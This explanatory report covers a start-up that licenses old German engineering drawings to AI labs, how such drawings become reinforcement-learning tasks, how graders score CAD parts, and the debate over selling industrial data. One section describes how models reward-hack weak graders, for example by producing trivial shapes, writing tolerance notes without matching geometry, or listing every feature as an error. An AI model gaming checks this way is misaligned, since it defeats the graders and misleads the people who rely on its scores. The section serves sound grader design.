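# General Data Company and the licensing of German engineering drawings to AI labs

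## What General Data Company does and what is known about it

General Data Company is a small start-up in San Francisco with European founders. It licenses decades-old engineering drawings and computer-aided design (CAD) files from family-owned manufacturers in Germany and turns them into exercises for training AI models. The founders say that large AI labs buy these exercises.

The news site Implicator.ai published the first account of the company on 21 November 2026. The article draws on an interview from 6 November, and much of it rests on the founders' word. No other detailed account has turned up in German or English, so most of what an outsider can say about the business comes from that interview.

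A search for the company soon turns up a different one. Craft's *General Data*, a company directory entry, describes a private firm in Cincinnati, founded in 1981, that sells labels, printers and barcode scanners. That firm's age, size and revenue do not apply to the start-up.

### The drawings and the firms that hold them

An engineering drawing tells a workshop how to make a part. It usually shows the part in several flat views and gives its dimensions, material, surface finish and tolerances, meaning how far each dimension may deviate from the stated value. Chris Brown of Caddi told the trade magazine Design World that the company's software, which digitises two-dimensional drawings, picks up the dimensions and tolerance callouts. Werk24, which sells a similar product, also lists threads, manufacturing notes, the parts list and the title block, which holds the drawing number and scale.

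A CAD file holds a part or an assembly as digital geometry, sometimes with the steps that built it, such as sketching a rectangle, extending it into a block, cutting a hole and rounding the edges. Exporting the part to a neutral format that a supplier's software can open usually removes those steps and keeps only the finished shape. The shape alone also leaves out tolerances. For example, a steel shaft that has to fit tightly in a ball bearing with a 20 mm bore may appear in the CAD model as a plain cylinder 20 mm across. The drawing may add the tolerance code k6, which at this size allows a diameter from 20.002 to 20.015 mm. A shaft turned to 19.95 mm would look the same on a screen but would be loose in the bearing. Some CAD files include tolerances too, but in many older archives only the drawings have them, which is a good reason to want both the files and the drawings.

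The suppliers belong to what Germans call the *Mittelstand*, the country's many small and medium-sized firms. Typically, one family owns the company, and often runs it, and the company makes a narrow range of products, many of them for other businesses. Such a firm can have drawings going back generations, and it tends to keep them on its own premises. In an interview on the website of Xometry, an online marketplace for custom-made parts, a software developer said that most CAD software in Europe still runs locally because companies are "very scared of sharing their data", and that this had been so for 20 years. The developer was building an AI product to work with that data, and so had some reason to stress how hard it is to get at. If the description is roughly right, the firms' files are unlikely to be in anyone's training data already, because they never left the firms' own computers.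 That is what would make them worth buying, but General Data Company's founders have to overcome the same fear at every firm they approach.

### What the company sells

In this report, an AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops large general-purpose models. A lab first trains a model on an enormous body of text and images, much of it from the public web. Later it uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and receives scores, and the lab's software adjusts it towards whatever scored well. Neither stage uses a factory's private files unless somebody supplies them.

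That practice is made up of training tasks. Each has a problem, the material a model needs to attempt it, and a way to score the attempt. For example, the problem might be to rebuild a bracket as a CAD file from a scan of its drawing. The grader, which is the program or model that scores the attempt, might compare the result with the manufacturer's own file.

According to its founders, General Data Company is a data broker that turns the drawings it licenses into tasks, which it sells to AI labs. A scan of an old drawing has no score attached, so a lab that bought a thousand of them would still have to work out what to ask and how to check the answers. The company offers more than access to the drawings only if it does that work well. Otherwise, a lab could reasonably prefer to license the drawings and write the tasks itself.

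Old drawings make the preparation harder. A German drawing from the 1970s may specify the steel St 37, whose modern counterpart is S235, and may mark surface finish with small triangles that later standards replaced. An experienced machinist can read both, but someone writing a task has to decide whether the model should learn the old notation or see a modern translation, and any translation mistake ends up in the answer key. Werk24 advertises software that reads standard drawings with at least 95% accuracy, and up to 99% with custom quality checks. These are Werk24's own figures. If the 95% refers to single entries, a drawing with forty entries would contain two errors on average, and accuracy would probably be lower on worn or faint originals. No description has turned up of how General Data Company cleans its files or how much of the checking engineers do, and this is one of the more useful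 things it could publish.

### How far the account can be checked

Outside sources support the background to the company's account. Engineering drawings hold manufacturing information that a shape alone lacks, software can extract at least some of it, and this work attracts investment. Design World reported that Caddi closed an $89 million funding round, bringing its total to $164 million. But Caddi's product helps companies use drawings they already work with, so its funding is decent evidence that old drawings have commercial value to manufacturers and very weak evidence that an AI lab would pay for them.

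The founders' statements are the only evidence of the sales. "Large AI labs buy our tasks" could describe a steady contract with several labs or one small trial order from each. A trial shows that somebody at a lab was curious, but a repeat order would be better evidence that the trade has a future, because it would suggest that the lab had used the tasks and found them worth more money. A manufacturer with an archive would want that evidence before signing.

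The company has not disclosed which labs are its customers, which manufacturers supply it or how much money it has raised. A lab may not want competitors to learn which skills it is training, and a manufacturer may not want its own customers to wonder whether drawings of their parts are included. The missing names are therefore little reason to disbelieve the founders, but without them outsiders cannot do the easiest checks, which are to ask a buyer whether the tasks were any good and a supplier what it agreed to. Without the funding figure, it is also hard to tell whether sales or investors are keeping the company going.

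No figure has turned up for what a manufacturer receives for its archive, nor any indication of whether it gets a single payment or a share of later sales. The difference could be large, because a broker can build many tasks from one drawing and sell the same task to more than one lab.

The confidentiality terms are not publicly known either. A careful owner would want to know whether the lab sees the firm's name, whether the broker removes the names of the firm's customers, whether the lab receives the original files or only tasks made from them, and what happens when the licence ends. A lab can delete the files but has no comparably simple way to remove what a model has already learned from them, so licensing an archive for training is hard to reverse, whatever the contract says about termination.

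## How an old drawing can become a training task

General Data Company has not published its method, so this section describes how researchers build such tasks in published work. Most of them build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. A benchmark task has the same parts as a training task, so the same methods should work fairly well for training tasks.

A simple example is a steel plate 100 mm long, 60 mm wide and 10 mm thick, whose drawing shows two through-holes marked 12H7. H7 is a tolerance code, like the k6 on the bearing shaft, and allows a 12 mm hole to have a diameter from 12.000 to 12.018 mm. Before a model can practise on this drawing, someone has to digitise it, read it, produce a correct CAD file to compare attempts with, remove whatever identifies the owner, write the assignment, build the grader and test the whole task.

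### From the archive to an answer key

A PDF exported directly from a CAD program may store its lines and text as objects that software can read, but a scan is only a picture of the page. *Ortho2CAD* (Joglekar, Regmi and Shimada, 2026) reports that manufacturers mostly exchange drawings as pictures, partly because the recipient cannot edit them, and that a person typically has to extract the information. An archive that goes back decades will hold many drawings in this form.

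A firm's archive will also hold many unusable records. *RealCADBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published parallel to the company's business, because part of the benchmark came from a purchased industrial archive. The researchers filtered about 200,000 raw records down to 125,489, removing corrupt files, duplicates and records that they could not match to one product. They also grouped records from the same product family so that near-copies of a part would not end up on both sides of a split. Near-copies are a problem for a broker too. If a firm made one flange in forty sizes, forty tasks from those drawings may teach a model little more than one task would.

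Next, software or a person reads the dimensions and notes. This means recognising characters such as "12H7" and matching the value to the right hole, or to two holes if "2×" precedes it. Mehdi (2026), in *Multimodal Retrieval and Product Structure Proposal from 2D Technical Drawings*, worked with 1,829 PDF drawings from the manufacturer Stera Technologies and points out that one page mixes title-block text, free-floating notes, dense dimensions, symbols and views of the part, which software does not recover equally well. The notes matter most for tolerances. Scheibel, in *Automatic Extraction of Dimensioning Requirements from Engineering Drawings*, built software that extracts such text for quality control.

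Older drawings are harder to read, and little published work measures how much harder. *MechVQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about mechanical drawings, states that it may not cover legacy blueprints or one company's drafting habits. At TU Wien, Riegelnegg is working with drawings of various periods and styles from two Austrian transport operators, ÖBB and Wiener Linien. The project extracts measures of complexity such as a part's outer dimensions, a much more modest goal than capturing every tolerance.

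The answer key for the plate is a correct CAD file. If the archive has one, somebody still has to check that it matches the drawing, because a workshop may have corrected the paper by hand without updating the file. If there is no file, somebody has to make one. Li and colleagues usually had none for their drawings, photographs and text descriptions. They generated candidate 3D models with several methods, used a Gemini model to edit and screen them, and then asked CAD practitioners to score the rest. They kept only about 17% of the candidates. The work involved is a good reason for a broker to prefer firms that kept both the drawings and the files.

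Sometimes an old system leaves only a mesh, a surface made of small flat facets with no record of how the part was built. *CADMAGEDDON* (Pavlov, Gavrilov and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source agent that rebuilds an editable part from a mesh. The agent runs on a single graphics processor, so owners do not have to upload proprietary designs. The rebuilt part's dimensions are numbers without names, so a task about changing a named parameter would need further work.

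Joglekar and colleagues could not find a large collection of real drawings with matching CAD models, so they wrote a program that produced over a million drawings from existing models. Each drawing gives only the three dimensions of the box around the part. An AI model has to estimate the bore of a tube from its proportions in the picture, which rules out any task about tolerances. The researchers dimensioned another 100 drawings by hand, for testing only. This line of research lacks real workshop drawings with full dimensions, which General Data Company says it has.

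Mehdi's results suggest that blanking out the title block is not enough to hide which company made a drawing. When Mehdi ran whole pages through image-recognition models, the pages clustered by the company that had drawn them rather than by the type of part. Layout and style alone were enough to identify the source. A broker could redraw every part on a neutral sheet, but this would remove the untidiness that makes an old drawing useful practice. A part's shape can also identify the owner if only one firm makes that part. How thoroughly a broker has to anonymize a drawing depends on its contracts and on trade-secret law.

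### Four types of assignment

A task specifies what the model receives, what it must produce and which tools it can use. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) gives the model only a drawing and general instructions in 40 of its 100 tasks. One drawing shows a linkage arm 56 mm long, with a 3 mm hole in one end and a 2 mm hole in the other. The model has to reconcile the views and save an editable part in FreeCAD, a free CAD program. When a lab uses such a set-up for training, the program, files and grader form an RL environment, a simulated workplace in which a model practises.

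Rebuilding a part from its drawing, as in this example, is well studied. The archive only needs to contain the drawing and a CAD file of the same revision.

A training task that involves revising a part for a new requirement needs at least two versions of the part and the reason for the change. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) gives the model a CAD program and one instruction, then measures on the finished solid whether the requested change is there and whether the protected features are unchanged. The model does not see these checks. The benchmark's parts come from open collections, whereas a manufacturer's revision history would supply changes that a customer or a workshop actually asked for. However, revision tables tend to be terse. An entry such as "hole was 11" records the change but not the reason, so a broker may need to find an engineer who remembers it.

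The best material for an error-finding task is rejected versions, inspection reports, and drawings corrected after the first batch went wrong. None of the CAD benchmarks named here includes such a task, so its design is partly guesswork. A task writer without these records could plant an error, for example by changing 12H7 to 12h7. The lowercase h is for shafts and would put the hole between 11.982 and 12.000 mm. This gives an exact answer key, but planted errors are likely to be simpler than real ones, which often involve two parts that do not fit each other. An old drawing may also contain mistakes that nobody recorded, and a grader would mark a model wrong for finding one.

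Planning how to manufacture a part requires records from outside the drawing office. Stera's drawings came with parts lists and work plans, which list the operations a part goes through, such as bending, welding and painting. Mehdi first had a model predict the free-text descriptions in these plans, and later had it predict production lines from the company's own list of 21. With the same model, the share of drawings with a completely correct plan rose from 36% to 60%. Inconsistent wording in the answer key had probably caused much of the earlier error.

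A work plan also depends on the machines a firm owned. A shop without a laser cutter would have sawn and milled the plate, and a grader that compares every attempt with that shop's plan will mark down a better method. The assignment should therefore list the available machines. The grader could also check a plan against rules, such as drilling before hardening, instead of comparing it with the original.

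A firm that kept only its final drawings and CAD files can supply rebuilding tasks and, with planted errors, some error-finding tasks. The other tasks depend on paperwork that the firm may have thrown away years ago.

### What reinforcement learning does with the scores

Suppose a model gets a drawing of a bracket and makes four attempts at a short program that builds the part. The grader scores the attempts 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, compares these scores with each other.

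The mean score is 0.5, and subtracting it from each score leaves -0.3, -0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread, is the square root of the average squared difference, which is the square root of 0.05, or about 0.224. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives the attempts' advantages, which are about -1.34, -0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

A model writes a program one token (a fragment of text such as a word or a few digits) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The update slightly changes the model's internal weights so that tokens from the attempts that scored 0.6 and 0.8 become more likely in the same situation, and tokens from the other two become less likely. The adjustment is proportional to each attempt's advantage, so the attempt that scored 0.8 counts three times as much as the one that scored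 0.6.

The grader returns one score for the whole program, so the update reinforces or discourages every token in an attempt equally. If the best bracket had one hole in the wrong place, the update makes that mistake more likely too. It takes many attempts across many drawings to separate the useful steps from those that happened to appear alongside them.

The comparison is also relative, so the update reinforces an attempt that scores 0.6, even if it is a poor bracket, because the others were worse on average. If the model improves and its next four attempts score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, a score of 0.6 gets an advantage of -1.34.

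Joglekar and colleagues trained a small open model in roughly this way, with eight attempts per drawing and a score of 0 for any program that failed to produce a solid. They subtracted the mean but did not divide by the standard deviation, following a later variant of the method whose designers found that the division can bias training. For example, if four attempts score 0.79, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, dividing gives advantages of about -1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so a difference of 0.01 moves the model slightly more than a difference of 0.3 did for the bracket. Without the division, the advantages are -0.01, 0, 0 and 0.01, and the model barely moves.

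Either way, the update has no information about the part except the score. Everything therefore depends on what the grader measures.

### A plate that scores 0.9997 and fails inspection

The usual score for a rebuilt part is the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = volume that lies inside both shapes ÷ volume that lies inside at least one of them

Two identical shapes score 1, and two that do not overlap score 0.

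Without holes, the example plate has a volume of 100 × 60 × 10 = 60,000 mm³. Each of the two holes removes π × 6² × 10, or about 1,131 mm³, so the correct part has 57,738 mm³. If a model omits one hole, its plate has 58,869 mm³ and contains the whole of the correct part. The IoU is then 57,738 ÷ 58,869, or about 0.981, which is a high score even though the plate can't be bolted down.

Another attempt has both holes, but one is 12.10 mm wide. This plate has about 19 mm³ less steel than the correct part, so the IoU is 57,719 ÷ 57,738, or about 0.9997. But the hole is 0.082 mm above its upper limit, so an inspector would reject the part. It is probably scrap, because adding steel back to a hole is difficult.

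This calculation uses exact volumes, but many graders use coarser measurements. Li and colleagues divide space into small cells, 96 along the longest side, and count the cells that each shape fills. On this plate a cell would be about 1 mm wide, while the wall of the oversized hole has moved by only 0.05 mm. Pavlov and colleagues note that BenchCAD, a benchmark of standard industrial parts, uses a grid of 64 cells a side. The error would probably not show up on either grid.

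Some graders also ignore size. Li and colleagues scale each attempt to fit the reference before comparing them, and they state that their IoU does not measure absolute accuracy in millimetres. A plate of 200 × 120 × 20 mm with 24 mm holes would therefore get a perfect 1. *ReCAD* (2025) normalises size in its training reward because its input images carry no absolute scale. A dimensioned drawing gives the part's actual size, so a grader for drawings does not need to ignore it.

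Measuring surfaces instead of volumes does not solve the problem. In *CADBench*, Doris, Sony and colleagues (2026) use a surface IoU that counts a point as correct if its distance from the target surface is within 1% of the part's diagonal. For the plate, that is about 1.2 mm, so every point on the oversized hole would pass. They acknowledge that measures of overall shape are too coarse for details such as the rounding of an edge.

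This weakness also affects training. In *BenchCAD*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward that was 80% IoU and 20% credit for using the essential CAD operations. A plate with a 12.10 mm hole uses the same operations as a correct one, so it would also score about 0.9997. These geometry scores are useful for training a model to produce roughly the right part, but they miss tolerance errors almost completely.

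### Graders that check tolerances

The remedy is to measure the hole. A grader can find the cylindrical faces in the finished solid, read their diameters and positions, and compare these with the limits on the drawing. It needs a small allowance for rounding, because CAD software may store a 12 mm hole as 11.9999999 mm, which would fail a lower limit of 12 mm.

The limits have to come from the drawing, because a grader with generic ones can pass bad parts. For Parametric CAD Bench, CAD engineers wrote the code that checks each task's dimensions, which is about as careful as published graders get. But the default allowance is 1%, so the 12.10 mm hole, which is 0.83% over 12 mm, would pass unless somebody had set a tighter limit for it. The benchmark's geometry score also gives full credit for volume when the error is at most 0.1%, and the oversized hole causes an error of only 0.03%.

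The table shows how much a proper check changes what the model learns. Of four attempts at the plate, one is correct, one has a 12.10 mm hole and two are missing a hole. The first grader uses IoU alone. The second bases half the score on IoU and half on the share of the two holes that exist and measure between 12.000 and 12.018 mm. The advantages shown are divided by the standard deviation.

| Attempt | IoU | Advantage, IoU only | Score with tolerance check | Advantage, with check |
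|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plate | 1.0000 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| One hole at 12.10 mm | 0.9997 | 0.98 | 0.75 | -0.52 |
| One hole missing | 0.981 | -1.00 | 0.74 | -0.61 |
| One hole missing | 0.981 | -1.00 | 0.74 | -0.61 |

With IoU alone, the update reinforces the scrap part almost as strongly as the correct one. Adding the tolerance check makes the update discourage the scrap part.

It is less clear how severe the penalty should be. Chen and colleagues combine a geometry score *g* and a specification score *s* as 2*gs* ÷ (*g* + *s*), so a zero on either makes the total zero. In a task with ten or more dimensions, each failed dimension lowers *s* by 0.1. A part with perfect geometry and one bad dimension would then get about 0.95, which is generous if that dimension is for a bearing seat. A grader could instead give zero for any failed tolerance, as an inspector would. But early in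 training, nearly every attempt might score zero, and the method would have nothing to compare. A reasonable compromise would be to give partial credit at first and apply a stricter rule later.

The drawing also specifies a tolerance for the hole, H7. If the model's file has a hole of exactly 12 mm but no H7 note, the workshop will use a looser general tolerance, so a good grader checks both the solid and the note.

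For revision tasks, a grader can change a dimension and rebuild the part. Singh and colleagues found that one generated program had wrongly tied the circle of bolt holes to the radius of a flange, an error that a check at a single size can miss. They also screen for some manufacturing problems by requiring walls at least 1 mm thick, holes at least 2 mm in diameter, and hole depths of no more than eight diameters. They say these are general screens and don't certify that a workshop can make the part. The rules don't cover tolerances or whether a tool can reach the feature, and the oversized hole passes all three.

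### How a model might exploit a weak grader

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to score well in ways the task writer never intended, which is known as reward hacking. *ConCAD* (2026) notes that a model rewarded only for writing programs that run easily learns to produce trivial shapes such as a cube, because those programs always run. Rewards for CAD therefore usually have several parts. *From Intent to Execution* (2025), for instance, combines a point for running with a geometry score and a softer score for how well the program fits the design intent.

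Tolerance checks have loopholes of their own. If the grader only searches the file for the text "12H7", a model can write the note and draw the hole at any size. If it only checks for two cylinders of the right diameter, the model can put them in the wrong place. In a revision task where the model chooses the tolerances, it might mark every surface with the tightest grade available. The part would pass any check that the pieces fit together, but it would be very expensive to make. The grader therefore needs to penalize unnecessary precision. A manufacturer's own drawings help with this because they show where experienced designers allowed a loose fit.

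A model with access to files could also search them for the answer, so Chen and colleagues keep the reference part and the checking code in a separate environment that the model cannot reach. They also reject files that contain a finished shape without the modelling steps that should have produced it.

A task writer may use another AI model, with a list of criteria, to grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as whether an explanation of an error makes sense. Li and colleagues use one that compares pictures of the finished part with the original input. It suits questions such as whether the part is recognisably the right product. A difference of a tenth of a millimetre is invisible in such a picture, so a model trained against this grader alone would learn to make parts that look right, whether or not their dimensions are accurate.

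A model can easily exploit an error-finding task by reporting everything as an error. If the grader counts only the real errors found, a list of fifty complaints that includes them all would get full marks, so the grader must also deduct points for false alarms. Old mistakes that nobody recorded then become a problem again, because the grader would treat them as false alarms. An engineer would have to review at least some of the "false" alarms by hand.

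### Trying the task out

If all four attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happens when a task is trivial or impossible. With a pass/fail grader, a model that passes half the time will produce a mix of passes and fails in about 88% of groups of four. That share falls to about 19% at a pass rate of 95% and about 4% at a pass rate of 1%. The computing time spent on the other groups is mostly wasted.

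A task can look impossible because it is broken. All 13 systems that Chen and colleagues tested scored zero on five of the 100 tasks in Parametric CAD Bench, though those tasks may just be hard. The first check in such a case is whether the reference part passes its own grader. The second is whether an engineer can solve the task from the same material, since an old drawing may lack a dimension that people in the workshop knew by heart. Zhang and colleagues also run every reference program before accepting it, and discard those that crash, take longer than 30 seconds or produce a solid with practically no volume.

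Triviality is harder to spot because a task can look demanding and still give marks away. Zhang and colleagues test for this by withholding the input. On their questions about pictures of parts, a model that received blank images still scored 0.375 out of 1, which shows how far guessing goes. For revision tasks they submit the original part unchanged. If the assignment is to add the second hole to the plate, doing nothing already earns an IoU of 0.981. They correct for this by counting only the improvement:

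corrected score = (IoU of the attempt - IoU of the unchanged part) ÷ (1 - IoU of the unchanged part)

Here both IoU values compare a part with the target. The unchanged plate now gets 0, as it should. But a plate whose new hole is 12.10 mm wide gets about 0.98, so the correction does not replace a tolerance check. A task writer can easily test a grader by submitting deliberately bad parts like this one, one for each critical dimension on the drawing.

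The right difficulty also depends on the model. A task that one model solves half the time may be trivial for its successor a few months later, so a broker would have to repeat these trials with each new generation and drop the tasks that have become too easy.

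## Three views of the trade in factory archives

People who sell company records to AI labs think factory archives hold knowledge that models lack and that labs will pay for. Sceptics think labs can get the same skills more cheaply in other ways. Several German politicians and business associations agree with the sellers that industrial data is valuable, but they want German industry to build on it at home.

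### The sellers: knowledge that never reached the web

Von Redecker of General Data Company gives the example of a nail maker with ninety years of records. A nail is a good test of the argument because it looks too simple to teach anyone much. Suppose the firm makes one from 3 mm wire, with a head 7 mm across and 1 mm thick. A machine grips the wire and flattens the protruding end into the head, which has a volume of about 38 mm³, so 5.4 mm of wire must protrude. A model can calculate that length with school geometry, but it can't work out that one supplier's wire kept cracking at the head, or what the firm changed to stop it. If the nail maker wrote such things down, its files may contain information that no textbook or website has.

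Often nobody wrote the reasons down, but the sellers' claim covers finished drawings too. If a workshop used one drawing for thirty years, failed batches and complaints gave it reasons to correct the drawing, so the tolerances are probably about right for the job. Real drawings do seem to be scarce in public, as Joglekar and colleagues found. But scarcity alone doesn't make a drawing useful to a lab, and published standards already cover some of what a drawing contains, such as the meaning of H7.

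Pierre-Louis Vouteau, chief executive of OOAK, makes a broader version of the argument. OOAK is a Paris start-up that licenses companies' emails, chats and project files and says its revenue is running at over $100 million a year. Vouteau argues that online content is a static account of what people wrote, while company records show what people were trying to do and how it turned out. *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) gives the example of an inventory order that OOAK can link to records of whether the goods reached a warehouse. The link matters for training because it supplies a score, based on whether the goods arrived, without anyone having to write an answer key.

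The usual alternative is to pay experts to make up workplace scenarios, which resemble real work much less closely, according to *This startup pivoted from EdTech into AI, and just hit $100M ARR* (Butcher, 2026). An expert who makes up a scenario about a late delivery will tend to include the facts needed to solve it. In a real company, the decisive fact may be in a chat message that mentions neither the order nor the customer. Vouteau told Butcher that the labs care about how people do their work, not who does it. OOAK gives the same reason for thinking it can remove names without spoiling the data.

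This argument fits OOAK's records better than it fits a drawing archive. A finished drawing shows what the designer settled on, but usually not the failed attempts or whether the part broke in service, so a firm would also need to supply its inspection reports and complaints. Some manufacturers have them. Mecasys (2025), a manufacturer offering its data for AI work, lists internal drawings for about 7,000 parts alongside inspection results, scrap and rework labels, and a history of claims. A seller with such an archive can make Vouteau's full argument. However, Mecasys's drawings only go back to 2015, and a firm is less likely to have kept matching inspection reports for a drawing from 1975.

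The sellers also argue that a small company could get to these archives first because American buyers leave German-language files in old formats alone. Language is a weak barrier, since current models read German well. Old formats are a stronger one, because files from discontinued CAD programs can be hard to open. The biggest obstacle is probably persuading the owner to release the files, most likely in German and in person. But American brokers can hire German speakers too if the archives turn out to be valuable, so the lack of competition is a good reason to start early, though it may not protect the business for long.

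### The sceptics: labs may not need the archives

The case against the trade is serious, but the sceptics are harder to name. Shao reports talk of a bubble among AI data brokers without identifying anyone who believes in one, and no named critic of General Data Company has turned up.

One argument is that labs are taking this work in-house. Here too, no named person has turned up making this argument about factory drawings, but OOAK's history lends it some support. In early 2024 Vouteau was working for Visely, a British education company, and approached OpenAI about building an AI tutor. OpenAI was more interested in Visely's maths problems, which came with answers, and eventually bought them without a broker. A lab could make the same kind of deal with a large manufacturer and have its own staff or models write the tasks.

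Secrecy gives labs another reason to write their own tasks. A request for a particular kind of data can reveal where a lab is trying to improve, so labs limit what they tell their suppliers, as Shao explains. A broker that doesn't know what a lab needs will sometimes prepare the wrong tasks.

Vouteau answers that much of the work comes after a company has signed. OOAK has to extract the records, remove identities, and piece together information from several tools before a lab can train on it. This describes the work fairly but doesn't explain why an outside company should do it, especially as models get better at reading scans and writing graders. Collecting the archives is probably the safer part of a broker's business. A lab can use software to write a thousand tasks but not to win the trust of a hundred family firms, and it may not want to negotiate that many small contracts.

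Another sceptical argument is that labs may need to buy fewer examples as models get better at transfer, meaning applying what they learn from one task to related ones. Shao makes this point in the article without attributing it to anyone else. It applies quite well to drawings, because the notation is largely standard. A model that has properly learned what H7 means on a steel plate should not need to learn it again on a gearbox housing. If a few hundred varied drawings teach the notation, a lab has little reason to buy another hundred thousand for that purpose.

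Transfer is less of a threat to the nail maker's records, because skill at reading drawings doesn't let a model identify which wire cracked. A seller could therefore accept the argument for common skills and still charge for unusual knowledge, although most of an ordinary archive would then be worth rather little. Vouteau also thinks that easier training will attract companies that want to build their own models as new customers. Transfer would help those companies too, so some might need less data than Vouteau hopes.

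Procedurally generated data could replace purchased drawings altogether. A program that creates a part from rules sets every dimension, so the answer key is correct by construction. Labs would not have to pay an owner or remove names from the drawings. The program can also make the next batch harder once a model does well on the last one, whereas the difficulty of an archive is fixed by the parts in it. Researchers already use generated data, partly because real drawings are so hard to get. CIMTT Kiel's *FabriCAD Dataset* consists entirely of parts from a program with rules for manufacturability, wall thickness and the placement of features. CIMTT Kiel intends it for benchmarking and for the early, general stage of training, but calls it highly simplified and unsuitable for production use, and warns that some of the parts are unrealistic.

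The sellers can cite work on German text in reply. Hartel and Dürr, writing for the German AI company Aleph Alpha, describe how the company used models to rephrase German web pages into roughly a trillion tokens. They found this valuable but point out that rephrasing only multiplies what exists and "creates no new knowledge". A drawing generator has a similar limit. If its author doesn't know that a certain wire cracks, no part it produces will reflect that.

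The comparison is imperfect because a model can learn things from practice that nobody put into the exercises. Chess programs became far stronger than any human by playing against themselves, starting with only the rules, which fit on a page. Training on generated parts could work the same way if a grader could simulate the wire, the machine and the customer accurately enough. But nobody has written down all the rules of a factory, and much of this disagreement is about how well a simulation can work without them.

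### The third view: an asset to keep at home

The best-known German advocates of industrial data mostly talk about using it and seldom about whether to sell it. Katherina Reiche, the economy minister, told the news agency dpa in August 2026 that Germany would probably not win the race to build large language models. The Schwarzwälder Bote reported in *Technologie* that she sees a much better chance in industrial AI, which makes machines and factories more autonomous, and that she counts Germany and Europe among the world's strongest places for data from complex production. DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, said in a position paper that it wants to keep value creation, control over data and strategic autonomy in Germany and Europe.

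People in industry make similar arguments. *Can Europe's industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?* (Forsdick, 2026) reports that Siemens is betting heavily on industrial AI and that European manufacturers hold data that could provide an edge. In Industriemagazin's *Europa hat das KI-Rennen verloren*, the car-industry consultant Engelbert Wimmer argues that the falling price of AI is shifting power in industrial business and gives Siemens, ABB and Bosch a historic chance. Vouteau similarly thinks that the leading labs' models now perform about equally well, so training data will decide which lab pulls ahead. If good models are cheap or interchangeable, whoever has the rare data is in a strong position. A broker concludes that now is the time to sell the data, but a manufacturer could just as well conclude that it should keep the data and rent the model.

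These statements need one more step to become a case against selling. Suppose two hundred German pump makers license their archives to an American lab. Each firm's drawings improve the lab's model only slightly, so each firm has good reason to take the fee. But together the drawings may teach the model to design a decent pump, and a new competitor in any country can then use that model. All two hundred firms might have been better off if they had all refused, but none could have prevented this by refusing alone. This is a real argument for treating the data as a national asset, but it depends on the sellers being right that the archives contain something valuable. If the sceptics are right, the firms lose very little by selling and should probably take the money while it is on offer.

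The sellers can reasonably reply that a licence leaves the drawings with the firm, and OOAK says its suppliers retain their intellectual property. German designers could also use the improved model. But a firm that already knows how to make a good pump gains less from it than one that doesn't, so the German firms could still lose some of their lead.

Bitkom's *Industrielle KI am Standort Deutschland skalieren* (2026) puts more weight on the data that German firms fail to use. Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, treats industrial AI as a matter of technological sovereignty and partly blames fragmented data for its slow spread. Of the companies that use AI, only 20% use it in production and 21% in research and development. Bitkom wants open data pools and shared data spaces so that German firms can develop models for their own industries. Its members sell software and IT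 services, and many of them would profit from such a programme. Its argument may still be right, but Bitkom is not a neutral judge of what manufacturers should do with their files.

There appears to be demand for a German alternative. In a Bitkom survey published in *Zum Digital-Gipfel* (2026), 96% of companies said they would prefer to use AI from Germany. The figure would be stronger evidence of demand if the question had included a price or a difference in quality.

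Keeping industrial data in Germany can still involve American companies. In October 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the data already inside German companies "a real advantage for Germany" and asked the Mittelstand to open its doors to AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Germany signs AI partnership with Nvidia at Berlin investment summit*. Merz was sharing the stage with the head of Nvidia, the American chipmaker. About a dozen German companies, including Siemens and Audi, were due to join the partnership, according to *Federal Government announces AI partnership with Nvidia* (2026). The economy ministry gave no details of its agreement, so it is unclear who would control any data that firms contribute.

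Some owners would object to a German pool as much as to an American buyer. Tech Soft 3D, a CAD software company, says the most useful CAD data usually cannot leave the company that made it, because it may reveal design intent, customer requirements and production knowledge. A firm with that worry has more to fear from a German competitor, which might be part of the pool, than from an American lab.

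Mecasys proposes a compromise. It would give partners read-only access to selected, anonymised data and let them train models on its data without exporting the raw files. It withholds raw customer drawings covered by confidentiality agreements. These terms protect the files, but a partner that keeps the trained model also keeps some of what the model learned from them.

### Where the views part

The three views lead to different answers on five questions:

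1. Do current models still make mistakes in designing parts that factory drawings could help to correct?
2. Does training on CAD files make a model better at parts it has not seen?
3. How much will labs pay for private records, and how long will they go on buying them?
4. Who has the right to license an old drawing, especially one that a firm made for a customer?
5. Would German manufacturers gain more from pooling their data than from selling it?

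## What AI models still get wrong when they design parts

Factory drawings are worth more to a lab if its models still make mistakes that the drawings could help correct. OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, posted on 3 November 2026, gives unusually direct evidence on this. It describes, among other things, a device that GPT-6 Astra, then the company's flagship model, designed from scratch. The device lets its owner talk to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

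According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra一周从零设计出可对话Codex的硬件设备* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, two employees ran the project on the side and had a finished design in less than a week. They wanted to see whether the model could create a device without anyone editing its work directly. Astra decided what the device should do and styled it, borrowing from games, toys and an earlier OpenAI collaboration with the keyboard maker Work Louder. It then designed the case and the internal structure that holds the components, chose the electronics, laid out a circuit board to fit the case, and wrote the software. A contract manufacturer delivered a small batch of prototypes in less than a month.

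The design would have needed several more rounds of review and revision before it was ready for production. Astra had not always fully accounted for the manufacturer's limits, tolerances, or details that matter in assembly. Such mistakes are easy to miss on a screen. For example, a milling cutter is round, so it can't leave a square inside corner in a pocket. Three parts that are each 10 mm thick fit into a 30.2 mm slot, but if each may be 0.1 mm too thick, the stack can reach 30.3 mm and jam. A screw may be in the right place but out of a screwdriver's reach once the circuit board is in.

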